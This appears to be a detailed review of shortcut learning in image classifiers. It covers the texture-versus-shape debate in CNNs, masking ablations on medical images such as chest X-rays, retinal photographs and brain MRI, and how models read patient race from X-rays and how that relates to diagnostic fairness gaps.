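Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) questioned the cue-conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. If people can't recognise the texture in many of the images, their strong preference for shape is less surprising.

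Kim and colleagues point out, too, that a ratio conceals how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape share as one that identifies 80% and 20%. A shape share can therefore rise because the network has become worse at texture. This seems to have happened with *adversarial training*, in which researchers train a network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. In one such network, the shape share on the cue-conflict images was 74%, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But on a separate test with white outlines on a black background, its score for recognising shapes was lower than the ordinary network's, 0.43 against 0.56. (The score averages 1 divided by the rank of the right category, so a network that always ranks it second scores 0.5.)

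That separate test is part of a benchmark in which Kim and colleagues present each cue alone. They chose ten categories with distinctive shapes for the outlines and ten with distinctive textures for the patterns. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 on outlines and 0.57 on textures. These scores show that the network can use either cue when it is clear but, as in the invented example, they don't measure how often each one matters in an ordinary photograph.

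So the same kind of network can look strongly biased or nearly neutral depending on the images. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija and Hoemann (2026) still assume that CNNs have a strong texture bias and propose a network that reduces it. They report a texture bias of 55% for their standard ResNet-50, compared with the 78% that Geirhos and colleagues found.

### Common ground

The two original studies contradict each other less than their titles do. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that texture matters more to CNNs than *global* shape. Burgert and colleagues found that suppressing texture reduced accuracy more than shuffling the large tiles did for 11 of the 12 networks, though the difference was often only a point or two. For people, shuffling the large tiles reduced accuracy more. Both studies therefore found that networks stay fairly accurate when the overall layout is wrong,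 and that people stay more accurate than most networks when detail is missing.

The remaining dispute is largely about details of intermediate size, and part of it is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although it contains many small bottle outlines. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as local shape. A network that recognises a cat from an ear and some whiskers, wherever they appear, could support either paper's title. The abstract of *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes the dispute partly to this confusion between sensitivity to local contours and an understanding of global shape.

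Kayyam's slides for that paper, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026), describe running both designs on the same small networks. The training images showed either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, so either cue alone was enough to tell them apart. When Kayyam switched the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cue they preferred was also the one they depended on more. But texture filled the whole frame in the texture-only images, while the shapes covered only part of it, and the task had only two categories, far fewer than ImageNet.

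Kayyam concludes that convolution itself causes the texture bias and that more data won't fix it. The experiment only weakly supports this, because a transformer and a simple network without convolution also did better with texture alone. Training on the repainted ImageNet pictures is evidence against it, since this raised the share of a ResNet-50's decisions based on shape from 22% to 81% without any change to its design. Kayyam replies that such training changes the behaviour but not the underlying mechanism.

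Doshi and colleagues (2025) tested global shape more directly, using pairs of images that arrange the same local pieces differently to depict different objects. A model can get both images right only by using the arrangement. Scores varied widely across 86 models, and the highest came from transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text. *The Shape of Events* (2026) also applies both cue-conflict images and shuffled tiles to one set of networks.

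Findings about whether ImageNet classifiers rely on texture or shape may not apply to classifiers trained on other kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical data sets and five sets of aerial and satellite photographs. Suppressing texture reduced the performance of the aerial and satellite networks much more than that of networks trained on everyday photographs. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on every medical data set, including skin lesions and blood cells, except the chest X-rays, which are already grey.

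## Retraining on medical images with the diagnostic region removed

Doctors diagnose many diseases from a particular part of an image. They look for pneumonia in the lungs, for instance, and for glaucoma mainly at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If a network can still make the diagnosis after researchers black out that part, something else in the image must predict the disease.

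In the usual test, a retrained ablation, researchers black out the diagnostic region in every training and test image and train a network on the masked images. They often train another network on the region alone. A network trained on whole images may respond unpredictably to a black area at test time, but these networks have already trained on images with black areas.

If a network retrained on images without the diagnostic region still scores well, the rest of the image must contain a useful cue, but a network trained on whole images may not rely on it. The cue may also be medically relevant. Heart failure can both enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect around the lungs, so the heart's appearance is legitimate evidence about the fluid even when the lungs are blacked out.

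### COVID-19 and the blacked-out lungs

In 2020 many groups reported that their networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. The COVID-19 images often came from newly assembled collections and the comparison images from older public ones, so a network could get the right answer by recognising which collection an image came from.

For *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2020), Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on the outer part. The results were similar to those in the published studies. Maguolo and Nanni concluded that several common testing procedures were unfair, because a network could do well by learning patterns in the data sets that had nothing to do with COVID-19.

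That discredits the tests, but it doesn't show what any published network relied on when the lungs were visible. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, of the University of Washington, investigated this in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). They ran several proposed models on X-rays from new sources, and performance dropped. This suggests that the models learned something specific to their original data, but it doesn't identify what, and differences between patients at the new hospitals could also have contributed to the drop.

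Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the researchers searched for the cues using saliency maps (which highlight the regions a model treats as important), generative methods that transform one image into another, and edits by hand. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, reported that the models ignored clinically significant signs and relied instead on characteristics such as text markers.

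Of these methods, editing images by hand gives the most direct evidence of reliance, while a saliency map mainly suggests which edits to try. The audit therefore provided evidence, which Maguolo and Nanni's experiment could not, that trained models used cues outside the lungs even when the lungs were visible.

### *Mask of Truth*

Researchers had put the COVID-19 data sets together in a hurry, so their faults might not be typical. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, ran a similar experiment on PadChest, an established collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, of which they kept 93,203. Software had already drawn the outline of the lungs on these. The researchers made five versions of the data and trained a separate set of CNNs on each:

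- the whole image
- the lungs alone, cut out along their outline
- a rectangle around the lungs
- everything except the lungs
- everything except the rectangle

Cutting out the lungs along their outline leaves the heart visible and creates a lung-shaped hole, which can carry information. Cutting out a rectangle around the lungs also removes the heart and hides the lungs' shape.

The networks had to detect five conditions. For effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, they reached AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 when the test images had the same masking as the training images. Networks given only the margins of the X-ray, outside the rectangle, still did well. Their lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia.

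So the margins of PadChest images contain cues for all five conditions. Sourget and colleagues could not identify them. When they mapped which areas raised a network's score for an enlarged heart, they found a pacemaker in one image, which makes sense because people with pacemakers often have heart disease. In images without the lungs, the map highlighted areas near the edge that contained nothing recognisable. Such maps could also miss a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. The networks may also have recognised patients. Sourget and colleagues describe an 80/20 split of the images but don't say whether all the images of one patient stayed on the same side.

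The researchers tested every network on every version of the images, so the study also contains fixed-model ablations. The networks trained on whole images had an AUC for effusion of 0.86 when the lungs were missing and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. The 0.86 is good evidence of reliance because these networks had trained with the lungs in view, yet could still rank patients by something else in the picture or by the shape of the hole.

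The AUC of 0.47 is harder to interpret. Sourget and colleagues take it to mean that the model cannot recognise effusion from the lungs alone. But networks trained on the lungs alone scored at least 0.85 on the same kind of picture, so the cut-out lungs contain a usable cue. The whole-image networks either had not learned that cue or could not use it in a picture that was mostly black. Their AUC rose to 0.91 when the researchers tested them on the rectangle instead, possibly because fluid turns the base of the lung white and software that traces the visible lung may leave the fluid outside the outline. If so, some of the 0.86 without the lungs may also come from the fluid. That can't explain the results of the networks trained outside the rectangle, which are stronger evidence that non-medical cues are available.

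A radiology resident with five years of experience read 75 of the test images, 15 from each version. The images with the lungs or the rectangle removed contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found 2. One of these was an enlarged heart, which the lung mask had left in view. The researchers see this as support for their view that the networks use features that experts don't consider relevant. The support is fairly weak, because the networks had trained on tens of thousands of masked images and the resident had practised on ten. The resident also had trouble with whole images, partly because the researchers did not say whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, which changes how large the heart appears.

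### Glaucoma with and without the optic disc

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye taken with three cameras, using the optic disc as the diagnostic region. This time the results were closer to what a doctor would hope for. They then tested all the networks on whole photographs from another collection, AIROGS.

| Trained on | AUC on Chákṣu, same masking | AUC on AIROGS, whole photographs |
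|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Disc alone | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Rectangle around the disc | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Without the disc, the networks did little better than guessing on Chákṣu. There were so few photographs that this is only modest evidence that the rest of the eye holds no cue. In *Deep Learning on Fundus Images Detects Glaucoma Beyond the Optic Disc* (2021), Hemelings and colleagues obtained good results with the disc removed. Glaucoma also damages nerve fibres outside the disc, so their networks may have been detecting the disease rather than relying on a shortcut.

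The high score for the disc alone is also weaker evidence than it looks. Doctors judge glaucoma by the size of the *cup*, a hollow in the middle of the disc, relative to the disc as a whole. The size of the disc itself is not a sign of the disease. To test whether the networks used it anyway, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the circular masks for one diagnosis and left them unchanged for the other. The networks trained on the disc alone were so sensitive to the size of the visible circle that the smallest enlargement brought their AUC to 1.0. This shows that a network can use the diagnostic region but respond to a property that isn't a sign of the disease. It doesn't show whether a network trained on whole photographs, which contain no such circle, uses disc size.

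The AIROGS column is meant to test another prediction, that networks trained without the diagnostic region should do badly on other data sets because shortcuts tend to be specific to one. Those networks did do badly, but so did the networks trained on the region alone. The same happened with chest X-rays from a different collection, ChestX-ray14, where the networks trained without the lungs or the rectangle scored between 0.51 and 0.63 and those trained on whole images scored between 0.56 and 0.72.

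Sourget and colleagues conclude that networks transfer poorly between populations. However, every external test used whole images, so for the networks trained on masked images, both the masking and the hospital changed. In glaucoma, the change in masking seems to have mattered more. The whole-photograph networks, for which only the collection changed, fell from 0.68 to 0.65, while the disc-only networks fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Testing each network on external images masked in the same way as its training images would separate the two effects.

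### Alzheimer's disease and the outline of the brain

Researchers commonly delete everything except the brain from brain scans before training a network on them. This step, called *skull-stripping*, is meant to remove distractions. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* that it introduces a distraction, because networks learn to use the sharp artificial edge it creates around the brain.

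The researchers took 990 MRI scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 people without it, matched for age and sex, from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large American research collection. They prepared the scans with and without skull-stripping. They also made black-and-white versions of both kinds by turning every point brighter than a threshold white and the rest black. With a low threshold, a stripped scan becomes little more than a white silhouette of the brain. A higher threshold also reveals the fluid-filled ventricles inside the brain and the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

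This produced eight versions of the data. The researchers trained the same small CNN up to 30 times on each version, using ten ways of dividing the participants and three random starting points. They kept all of a person's scans on the same side of each division. They also tested the networks on scans from two Austrian studies, one of healthy volunteers and one of dementia patients.

| AUC | Grey | Black and white, low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
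|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, skull left in | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ADNI, skull stripped | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Austrian scans, skull left in | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Austrian scans, skull stripped | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Removing the shades of grey from skull-stripped ADNI scans hardly changed accuracy, which was 82% with them and between 78% and 82% without them. Accuracy on unstripped grey scans was only 71%. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the brain's volume and contour and barely use the texture of its tissue, and that stripping causes this by adding the contour. They call this a Clever Hans effect.

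The experiment shows that the shape of the brain is enough for about 80% accuracy. It can't rule out a small contribution from texture, because each test set contained only about 54 people and accuracy varied by several points from run to run. It also doesn't show what the networks trained on grey scans relied on.

The researchers used heat maps to address that question. The maps for stripped grey scans correlated much more strongly with those for stripped black-and-white scans (0.51 to 0.58) than with those for unstripped scans (0.08 to 0.23), and their highest values lay mostly along the edge of the brain. This supports the researchers' account, though the top 10% most important areas in the grey and black-and-white maps overlapped by only about 15% to 17%.

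Whether the outline is a shortcut depends on why the outlines differ. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, as a marker of it. A network that responds to shrinkage is using a real effect of the disease, even if ageing and other diseases can also shrink the brain. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge that volume is a well-established feature. The outline would be a shortcut in the sense used here if the stripping software cut differently around patients' brains for a reason other than shrinkage, or if someone claimed that the network detected changes in tissue texture.

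The comparison within ADNI doesn't distinguish real shrinkage from errors by the software. Stripping raised accuracy by about ten points, but it may have done so by removing distractions, as intended. The researchers had also tuned the network's design on stripped scans, which could have disadvantaged the unstripped ones. Unstripped black-and-white scans, which had no artificial edge, still reached 0.78 at the high threshold. In those scans, the networks presumably used the ventricles and hippocampus, where doctors also look for signs of the disease.

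The researchers had already stretched and squeezed every brain to fit a standard template, which removes part of the difference in size. Any differences that remain in the outline could come from shrinkage, a poor fit to the template or an error in skull stripping.

The Austrian scans better support the researchers' choice of word. On these scans, the advantage of stripping almost disappeared, with AUCs of 0.73 for stripped grey scans and 0.72 for unstripped ones. The networks trained on silhouettes performed close to chance. Tinauer and colleagues found that stripping had produced a systematic difference in brain volume between the ADNI and Austrian scans, and they suggest that this caused the failure.

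That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also failed on unstripped black-and-white scans. At the middle threshold, their AUC on these scans fell from 0.73 to 0.53, even though the volumes of the unstripped scans were similar in the two collections. The black-and-white conversion may transfer badly. The Austrian patients and volunteers also came from different studies, so any difference between those studies could have helped or hurt the networks.

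ADNI has a similar weakness. In the pool of scans the researchers drew from, one site supplied 40 scans of patients and none of healthy people, and another supplied 80 of healthy people and none of patients. Matching for age and sex does not prevent a network from learning to recognize the site. A more direct test of the stripping hypothesis would be to strip the same scans with different software and see whether a trained network's diagnoses change, or to compare the software's outlines with ones that experts drew by hand.

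### Autism in photographs of the retina

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) reported the most extreme result in this area in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*. They trained CNNs on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to distinguish 479 children and adolescents with autism from 479 without it. The two groups had the same average age and the same proportion of boys. On participants not used in training, the AUC and accuracy were both 1.00. The AUC for the autism diagnosis stayed at 1.00 when the researchers divided the participants differently.

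They then used an ablation to find which part of the eye the networks used. A heat map ranked the areas of each photograph by their importance to the networks. The researchers blacked out the least important 5%, measured the AUC, blacked out another 5%, and continued. With 10% of the photograph left, the AUC was still 1.00, and even with 5% left it had not fallen noticeably. The remaining part contained the optic disc.

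Kim and colleagues conclude that the disc is crucial for recognising autism. They note that earlier studies had found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in the retinas of autistic people, and that this layer's thickness is related to the disc's area. They suggest that changes in the retina reflect changes in the brain, since the two develop from the same tissue.

Although the images look much like those in *Mask of Truth*, this was a fixed-model ablation. The paper describes testing trained networks on the erased photographs and doesn't mention retraining. The results show that the small remaining area was enough for these networks, but not that they needed the disc. Each photograph had its own heat map, so the shape and position of the remaining area varied and might have helped reveal the diagnosis.

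Critics offer the simpler explanation that the networks recognised how and when the hospital had taken the photographs. The researchers recruited the participants with autism through the psychiatry department between April and October 2022. The comparison photographs came from the eye department's records and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Most of the comparison photographs also had panels showing the patient's age, sex and examination date. The researchers cropped 10% from the top and bottom of every photograph to remove the panels.

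Cropping removes the panels but not any other differences between the two sets. If the cameras, lighting or image files differed, traces could remain throughout the picture, including in the disc. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) compares two retinal camera platforms and finds that image quality differs between them, and that performance drops sharply between cameras for some diseases but hardly at all for others. Kim and colleagues argue that using a single hospital controlled for variation in photography. That is true only if the hospital photographed both groups in the same way, which is hard to assume when one set spans seven months and the other fifteen years.

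The ablation can't distinguish between the two explanations. The AUC should stay high when only the disc is visible if the disc carries the sign of autism, but also if a camera difference affects the whole photograph, because every patch would then contain that difference. It would be more informative to remove the disc and keep the rest of the image, or to show the networks a patch of the same size from elsewhere in the retina. If the camera explanation is correct, a network retrained on such patches should still do very well.

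Other results in the paper fit the camera explanation better. Kim and colleagues also trained networks to separate severe from milder autism. These participants were all recruited in the same way, so the networks could no longer use differences in collection to tell the groups apart, and performance fell sharply. The AUC was 0.74 when a trained observer rated severity using a standard assessment, and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, when the rating came from a questionnaire that caregivers usually fill in. This isn't conclusive, because severity may leave a fainter trace in the eye than autism itself, if either leaves one, and these comparisons used far fewer photographs (305 and 556, compared with 1,890).

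The perfect score is a reason for doubt. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and sometimes get it wrong, so the output of a network that responded to a biological sign of autism should differ from the recorded diagnosis in at least some of these cases. The groups could also overlap heavily in the thickness of their nerve fibre layer, even if one group's is thinner on average. A network could score perfectly by detecting which set a photograph was stored in, because the set always matches the recorded label.

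Kim and colleagues also report that their networks' predictions were much less certain for 962 photographs of diseased eyes from another collection, and take this as a sign that the networks can detect unfamiliar images. Those photographs differed from the originals in both source and the diseases shown, so differences between cameras might also explain the lower certainty.

The strongest evidence would come from new photographs of children with and without autism, taken in the same room, with the same camera and during the same months. An easier check would be to photograph non-autistic children with the equipment used for the autism group and run the existing networks on those photographs. If the networks labelled most of these children autistic, the camera explanation would be hard to reject.

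### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Researchers can also look for hidden cues by training a model to predict something an image shouldn't reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling did this in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research* (2024). They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard CNN, to predict from knee X-rays alone whether patients avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

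Hill and colleagues linked the network's predictions of beer drinking to several confounders that could be inferred from the knee X-rays. Nobody thinks beer itself leaves a detectable mark on the knee, but an X-ray can contain information about a patient's sex, for example, and men and women differ in how much beer they drink. The researchers also found that they couldn't eliminate the problem simply by removing or adjusting the relevant features before training.

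An AUC of 0.73 is well above chance, and in a study of a plausible disease, readers might have mistaken it for a discovery. It is also almost the same as the 0.74 that Kim and colleagues report for the severity of autism, but results from knees in one data set don't set a baseline for eyes in another, so researchers need to run the check on their own images. With the retinal photographs, they could train the same network on the comparison group alone to predict the year of the examination. If the network succeeded, that would show that the photographs contain traces of when the hospital took them, even with the dates cropped out.

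## What lets a model read race from an X-ray, and whether diagnosis uses it

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which most radiologists believe they can't do themselves. They trained standard CNNs on chest X-rays to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, even on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. Networks also did well on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

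Researchers have since disagreed about what in an X-ray reveals race, and about whether networks trained to diagnose disease use that information. A network that does could make systematic mistakes about one group, and a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice them.

### Testing the obvious explanations

Gichoya and colleagues tested several traits that might differ between racial groups and show up on an X-ray. An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), gives many of the details.

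| Possible explanation | What the researchers did | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predicted race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predicted race from density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Predicted race from the two together | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predicted race from the disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size | Predicted race from all of them together | 0.64–0.65 |
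| Bone density | Trained networks on X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed | 0.945–0.960 |
| One part of the image | Trained networks on X-rays with one ninth blacked out | 0.90–0.91 |

In the first five rows, the researchers used no image, so a low AUC means the trait carries little information about race. In the last two, they removed the suspected cue from the image and trained a new network, so a high AUC means other cues are enough to predict race.

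A weak result for a number in the patient's record, such as body-mass index, doesn't quite rule out the physical trait it measures, because the index is a single figure, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are. Comparing patients of similar build is more informative, and when the researchers did this, the image networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99. The networks also scored 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays whose labels recorded no disease.

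When the researchers trained a network on data in which the racial groups had the same mix of diseases, its AUC for Black patients was only 0.75. Equalising the mix usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set could explain the drop. But differences in disease may also account for more of the original performance than one would infer from the labels. The bone test is limited too because, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge, they could not check whether some bone remained visible after the dimming.

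To find out whether the cue was in one place, such as a marker in the corner of the X-ray, the researchers divided each image into nine squares. Blacking out any one square and retraining made little difference. They also trained a network on each square alone, enlarged to full size. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.87 or 0.88 for the top three squares, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle three, and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom three. Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image is usually almost as good as the whole, which is fair for the top row but overstates the results for the other two.

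The preprint also reports a test on X-rays with either the lungs or everything around them removed. The AUC was 0.93 to 0.94 on whole X-rays, 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs removed, and 0.68 to 0.74 with only the lungs visible. The researchers describe altering the test images, so both the missing content and the black areas may have lowered the AUC, as in the masking experiments on disease classifiers.

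### Filtering out coarse and fine detail

Gichoya and colleagues then asked whether race shows up in the broad structure of an X-ray or in its fine texture. Any image can be written as a sum of striped patterns, from very broad stripes to very fine ones, running in every direction. A calculation called the *Fourier transform* finds how strong each pattern is. The results form a square grid with the broadest patterns at the centre and finer ones further out. The experiment then had four steps:

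1. Draw a circle of a chosen diameter around the centre of the grid.
2. For a low-pass filter, set everything outside the circle to zero, which keeps the broad patterns. For a high-pass filter, set everything inside it to zero, which keeps the fine ones.
3. Reverse the transform to turn the grid back into a picture.
4. Train a new network on pictures filtered in this way, and test it on other pictures filtered in the same way.

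A low-pass filter removes more frequencies as the circle shrinks, and a high-pass filter removes more as it grows. The researchers repeated the procedure on MIMIC-CXR X-rays with circles of many diameters. They plotted the AUCs for these two filters but did not list the values.

With low-pass filtering, the AUC stayed high until the diameter fell to about 10. By then a person sees an obviously blurred and degraded picture. With high-pass filtering, it stayed high up to a diameter of about 100, even though the sample images show no visible anatomy. The radiologists on the team could not tell that these pictures were X-rays at all. (A caption in the preprint says that the "diameter" is really the radius, so the circles may have been twice as wide.)

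The researchers did list the AUCs for a *band-pass filter*, which keeps only the ring between two circles. These are for White patients against everyone else:

| Ring kept, by diameter | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.86 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.86 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.87 |
| 75 to 100 | 0.85 |
| 100 to 125 | 0.84 |
| 125 to 150 | 0.75 |

Removing one of these rings left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and removing everything between 10 and 150 still left it at 0.82. Shrinking the X-rays had a larger effect, but the decline was surprisingly gradual. The AUC was at least 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, about 0.9 at 80 by 80, and still 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 by 4, where the image is sixteen grey squares.

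All of these networks were trained on filtered or shrunken images, so the results show only which information is available for predicting race. Fine detail alone is enough, and so is coarse structure alone. A network trained to predict race from ordinary X-rays may use either one, and a network trained to find pneumonia may not use this information at all.

In another experiment in the preprint, the researchers blurred the test images but apparently not the training images. The AUC fell from 0.93–0.94 to 0.59–0.64 according to their table, or to 0.64–0.72 according to their text. A network trained on sharp images thus lost most of its ability on blurred ones, even though networks retrained on low-pass images did well. The comparison is only rough because the two kinds of blur may have differed in strength.

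A signal in every band could still come from a single source. A sharp edge contributes to both broad and fine patterns, and a change in contrast affects patterns of every width across the whole picture. A single difference in how hospitals take or process X-rays could therefore produce much the same results.

### Views, grey levels and cropping

Gichoya and colleagues argued that this couldn't be the main explanation because the networks worked at other hospitals and because networks trained on images from a single type of equipment also did well. They wrote that the hospitals in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the same locations and processes for everyone, "presumably independently of race".

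Later studies questioned that presumption. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that patients X-rayed from back to front are generally healthier than those X-rayed from front to back, so the view is a clue to how ill a patient is. If patients in one racial group are more often too ill for the back-to-front view, the view also becomes a clue to race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter (2024) found technical settings such as the view to be major contributors to race detection.

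The view can't easily be the whole explanation, because it has only two values. It could reach an AUC of 0.97 by itself only if the groups differed greatly in how they were X-rayed, for example if the hospital took 97% of one group's X-rays from the front and 3% of the other's. Other settings could add to the effect, and many small differences could add up to a strong cue.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) removed the anatomy from each image by counting how many pixels it had of each brightness and ignoring where they were. Sutariya and Petersen report that race was still identifiable from these counts. This is compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' finding that average brightness was useless (an AUC of 0.50), because two images can have the same average and very different spreads of light and dark.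 The result doesn't show whether the signal comes from patients' bodies or from the imaging process, since tissue, exposure and software can all change the grey levels.

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether preprocessing the images would remove the race signal. They trained a CNN to diagnose disease on MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation. They repeated this with three kinds of preprocessing. *Lung masking* blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. *Lung cropping* trims the image to a rectangle containing the lungs. *CLAHE* evens out the contrast within small tiles of the image.

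| Preprocessing | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert | Racial gap in diagnosis AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

On CheXpert, masking removed a little under half of the above-chance AUC for predicting race, and cropping removed about a quarter. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because masking also worsened diagnosis.

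On MIMIC-CXR, however, neither method made much difference. If cropping had removed information about race from the images, the race AUC should have fallen there too. The researchers trained the race layer on MIMIC-CXR and used CheXpert only for testing. The drop on CheXpert may therefore mean that what the layer had learned at one hospital transferred less well to the other, not that the cropped images contained less information about race.

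The race AUCs are also far below the 0.91 to 0.99 that Gichoya and colleagues reported, mainly because this network was trained to diagnose disease and only its last layer was trained to predict race. They are still below the 0.80 to 0.86 from a similar test in the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues. Sutariya and Petersen excluded side views, kept one X-ray per patient, and built a test set with similar numbers of each disease in each racial group. Any of these choices could have removed cues to race, but Sutariya and Petersen also used far fewer images, so the difference in AUC between the two studies doesn't measure how much the cues mattered.

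### Readable from the network, but used?

The practical concern is *underdiagnosis*, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. Their 2021 study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that chest X-ray models did this more often for patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes.

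Gichoya and colleagues connect this to their own result, writing that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different health outcomes, although they say their study did not establish any new disparities. The closest thing to evidence is a test in the preprint, in which the researchers could predict race from a frozen diagnostic network. They concluded that such networks are likely to incorporate racial cues into their decisions.

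That conclusion doesn't follow from the test. A network of this type reduces each X-ray to 1,024 numbers, and its last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score for, say, pneumonia. Suppose one of the 1,024 numbers tracks race perfectly but has a weight of zero. A researcher who trains a new last layer can give that number a large weight and predict race from it, yet changing it would never change the pneumonia score. (The same distinction between readable and used information arises inside language models.)

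Glocker and colleagues (2023) made this argument by comparing diagnostic networks with a network trained on ImageNet photographs. By Sutariya and Petersen's summary, race was about as readable from one as from the other, so training on diagnosis had added little or no information about race. This is good evidence that the diagnostic networks had not learned to detect race *because* it helped with diagnosis. It is weaker evidence that they don't use race in diagnosis, since a diagnostic network's last layer could still give weight to racial cues like those the photograph network happened to pick up.

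They don't deny that performance differs between groups. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, cites an evaluation by Glocker and colleagues in which a combined measure of correct detections and false alarms for fluid around the lungs was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. They object to concluding, from a readable cue and a performance gap, that the cue caused the gap.

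Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence for such a link. Their main finding was that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest *fairness gaps*, meaning differences in diagnostic performance between groups (MIT, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reprinted by Everyday AI). The researchers suggest that these models may use demographic shortcuts.

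This goes further than showing that race is readable, because there would be no obvious reason for a cue to track the gaps if no model used it. But something else could produce both better race prediction and larger gaps. If a hospital took one group's X-rays more often with portable machines, a network sensitive to the machine would be better at predicting race and might also diagnose that group less well, without using race as such. The four networks in Sutariya and Petersen's table also don't follow the pattern. Lung masking gave the lowest race AUC on CheXpert but the largest racial gap in diagnosis, although the gaps are too close together for this to be more than a hint.

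*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one general-purpose X-ray model's internal representation contained more information about race than radiologists could extract from the images. The model's performance gaps between groups were also larger than the radiologists'. Because these results come from one model, they can't show whether the gaps would shrink if race were harder to read.

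### Where the gaps appear

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the gaps in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, a separate study from the X-ray swaps described earlier. They built 117 models for 13 findings on chest X-rays. Each model was a simple classifier on top of a frozen *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and used one decision threshold for all patients.

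Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, but many had one in their false alarm rate. In MIMIC-CXR, 107 models did, and the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In CheXpert, 54 models did, and the median gap was 6.

In the data pooled across hospitals, one model wrongly reported a collapsed lung on 34% of X-rays of Asian patients without one, compared with 11% for Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so some of that gap could be a difference between hospitals. Holding the view and the patient's age constant as well as the hospital reduced the number of models with significant differences in false alarms, but only to 88.

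The same pattern appeared with an untrained encoder with random weights, so a gap in false alarms doesn't require an encoder that has learned to recognise race. However, the classifier on top was trained on X-rays and could have used any of the encoder's outputs that happened to vary with race.

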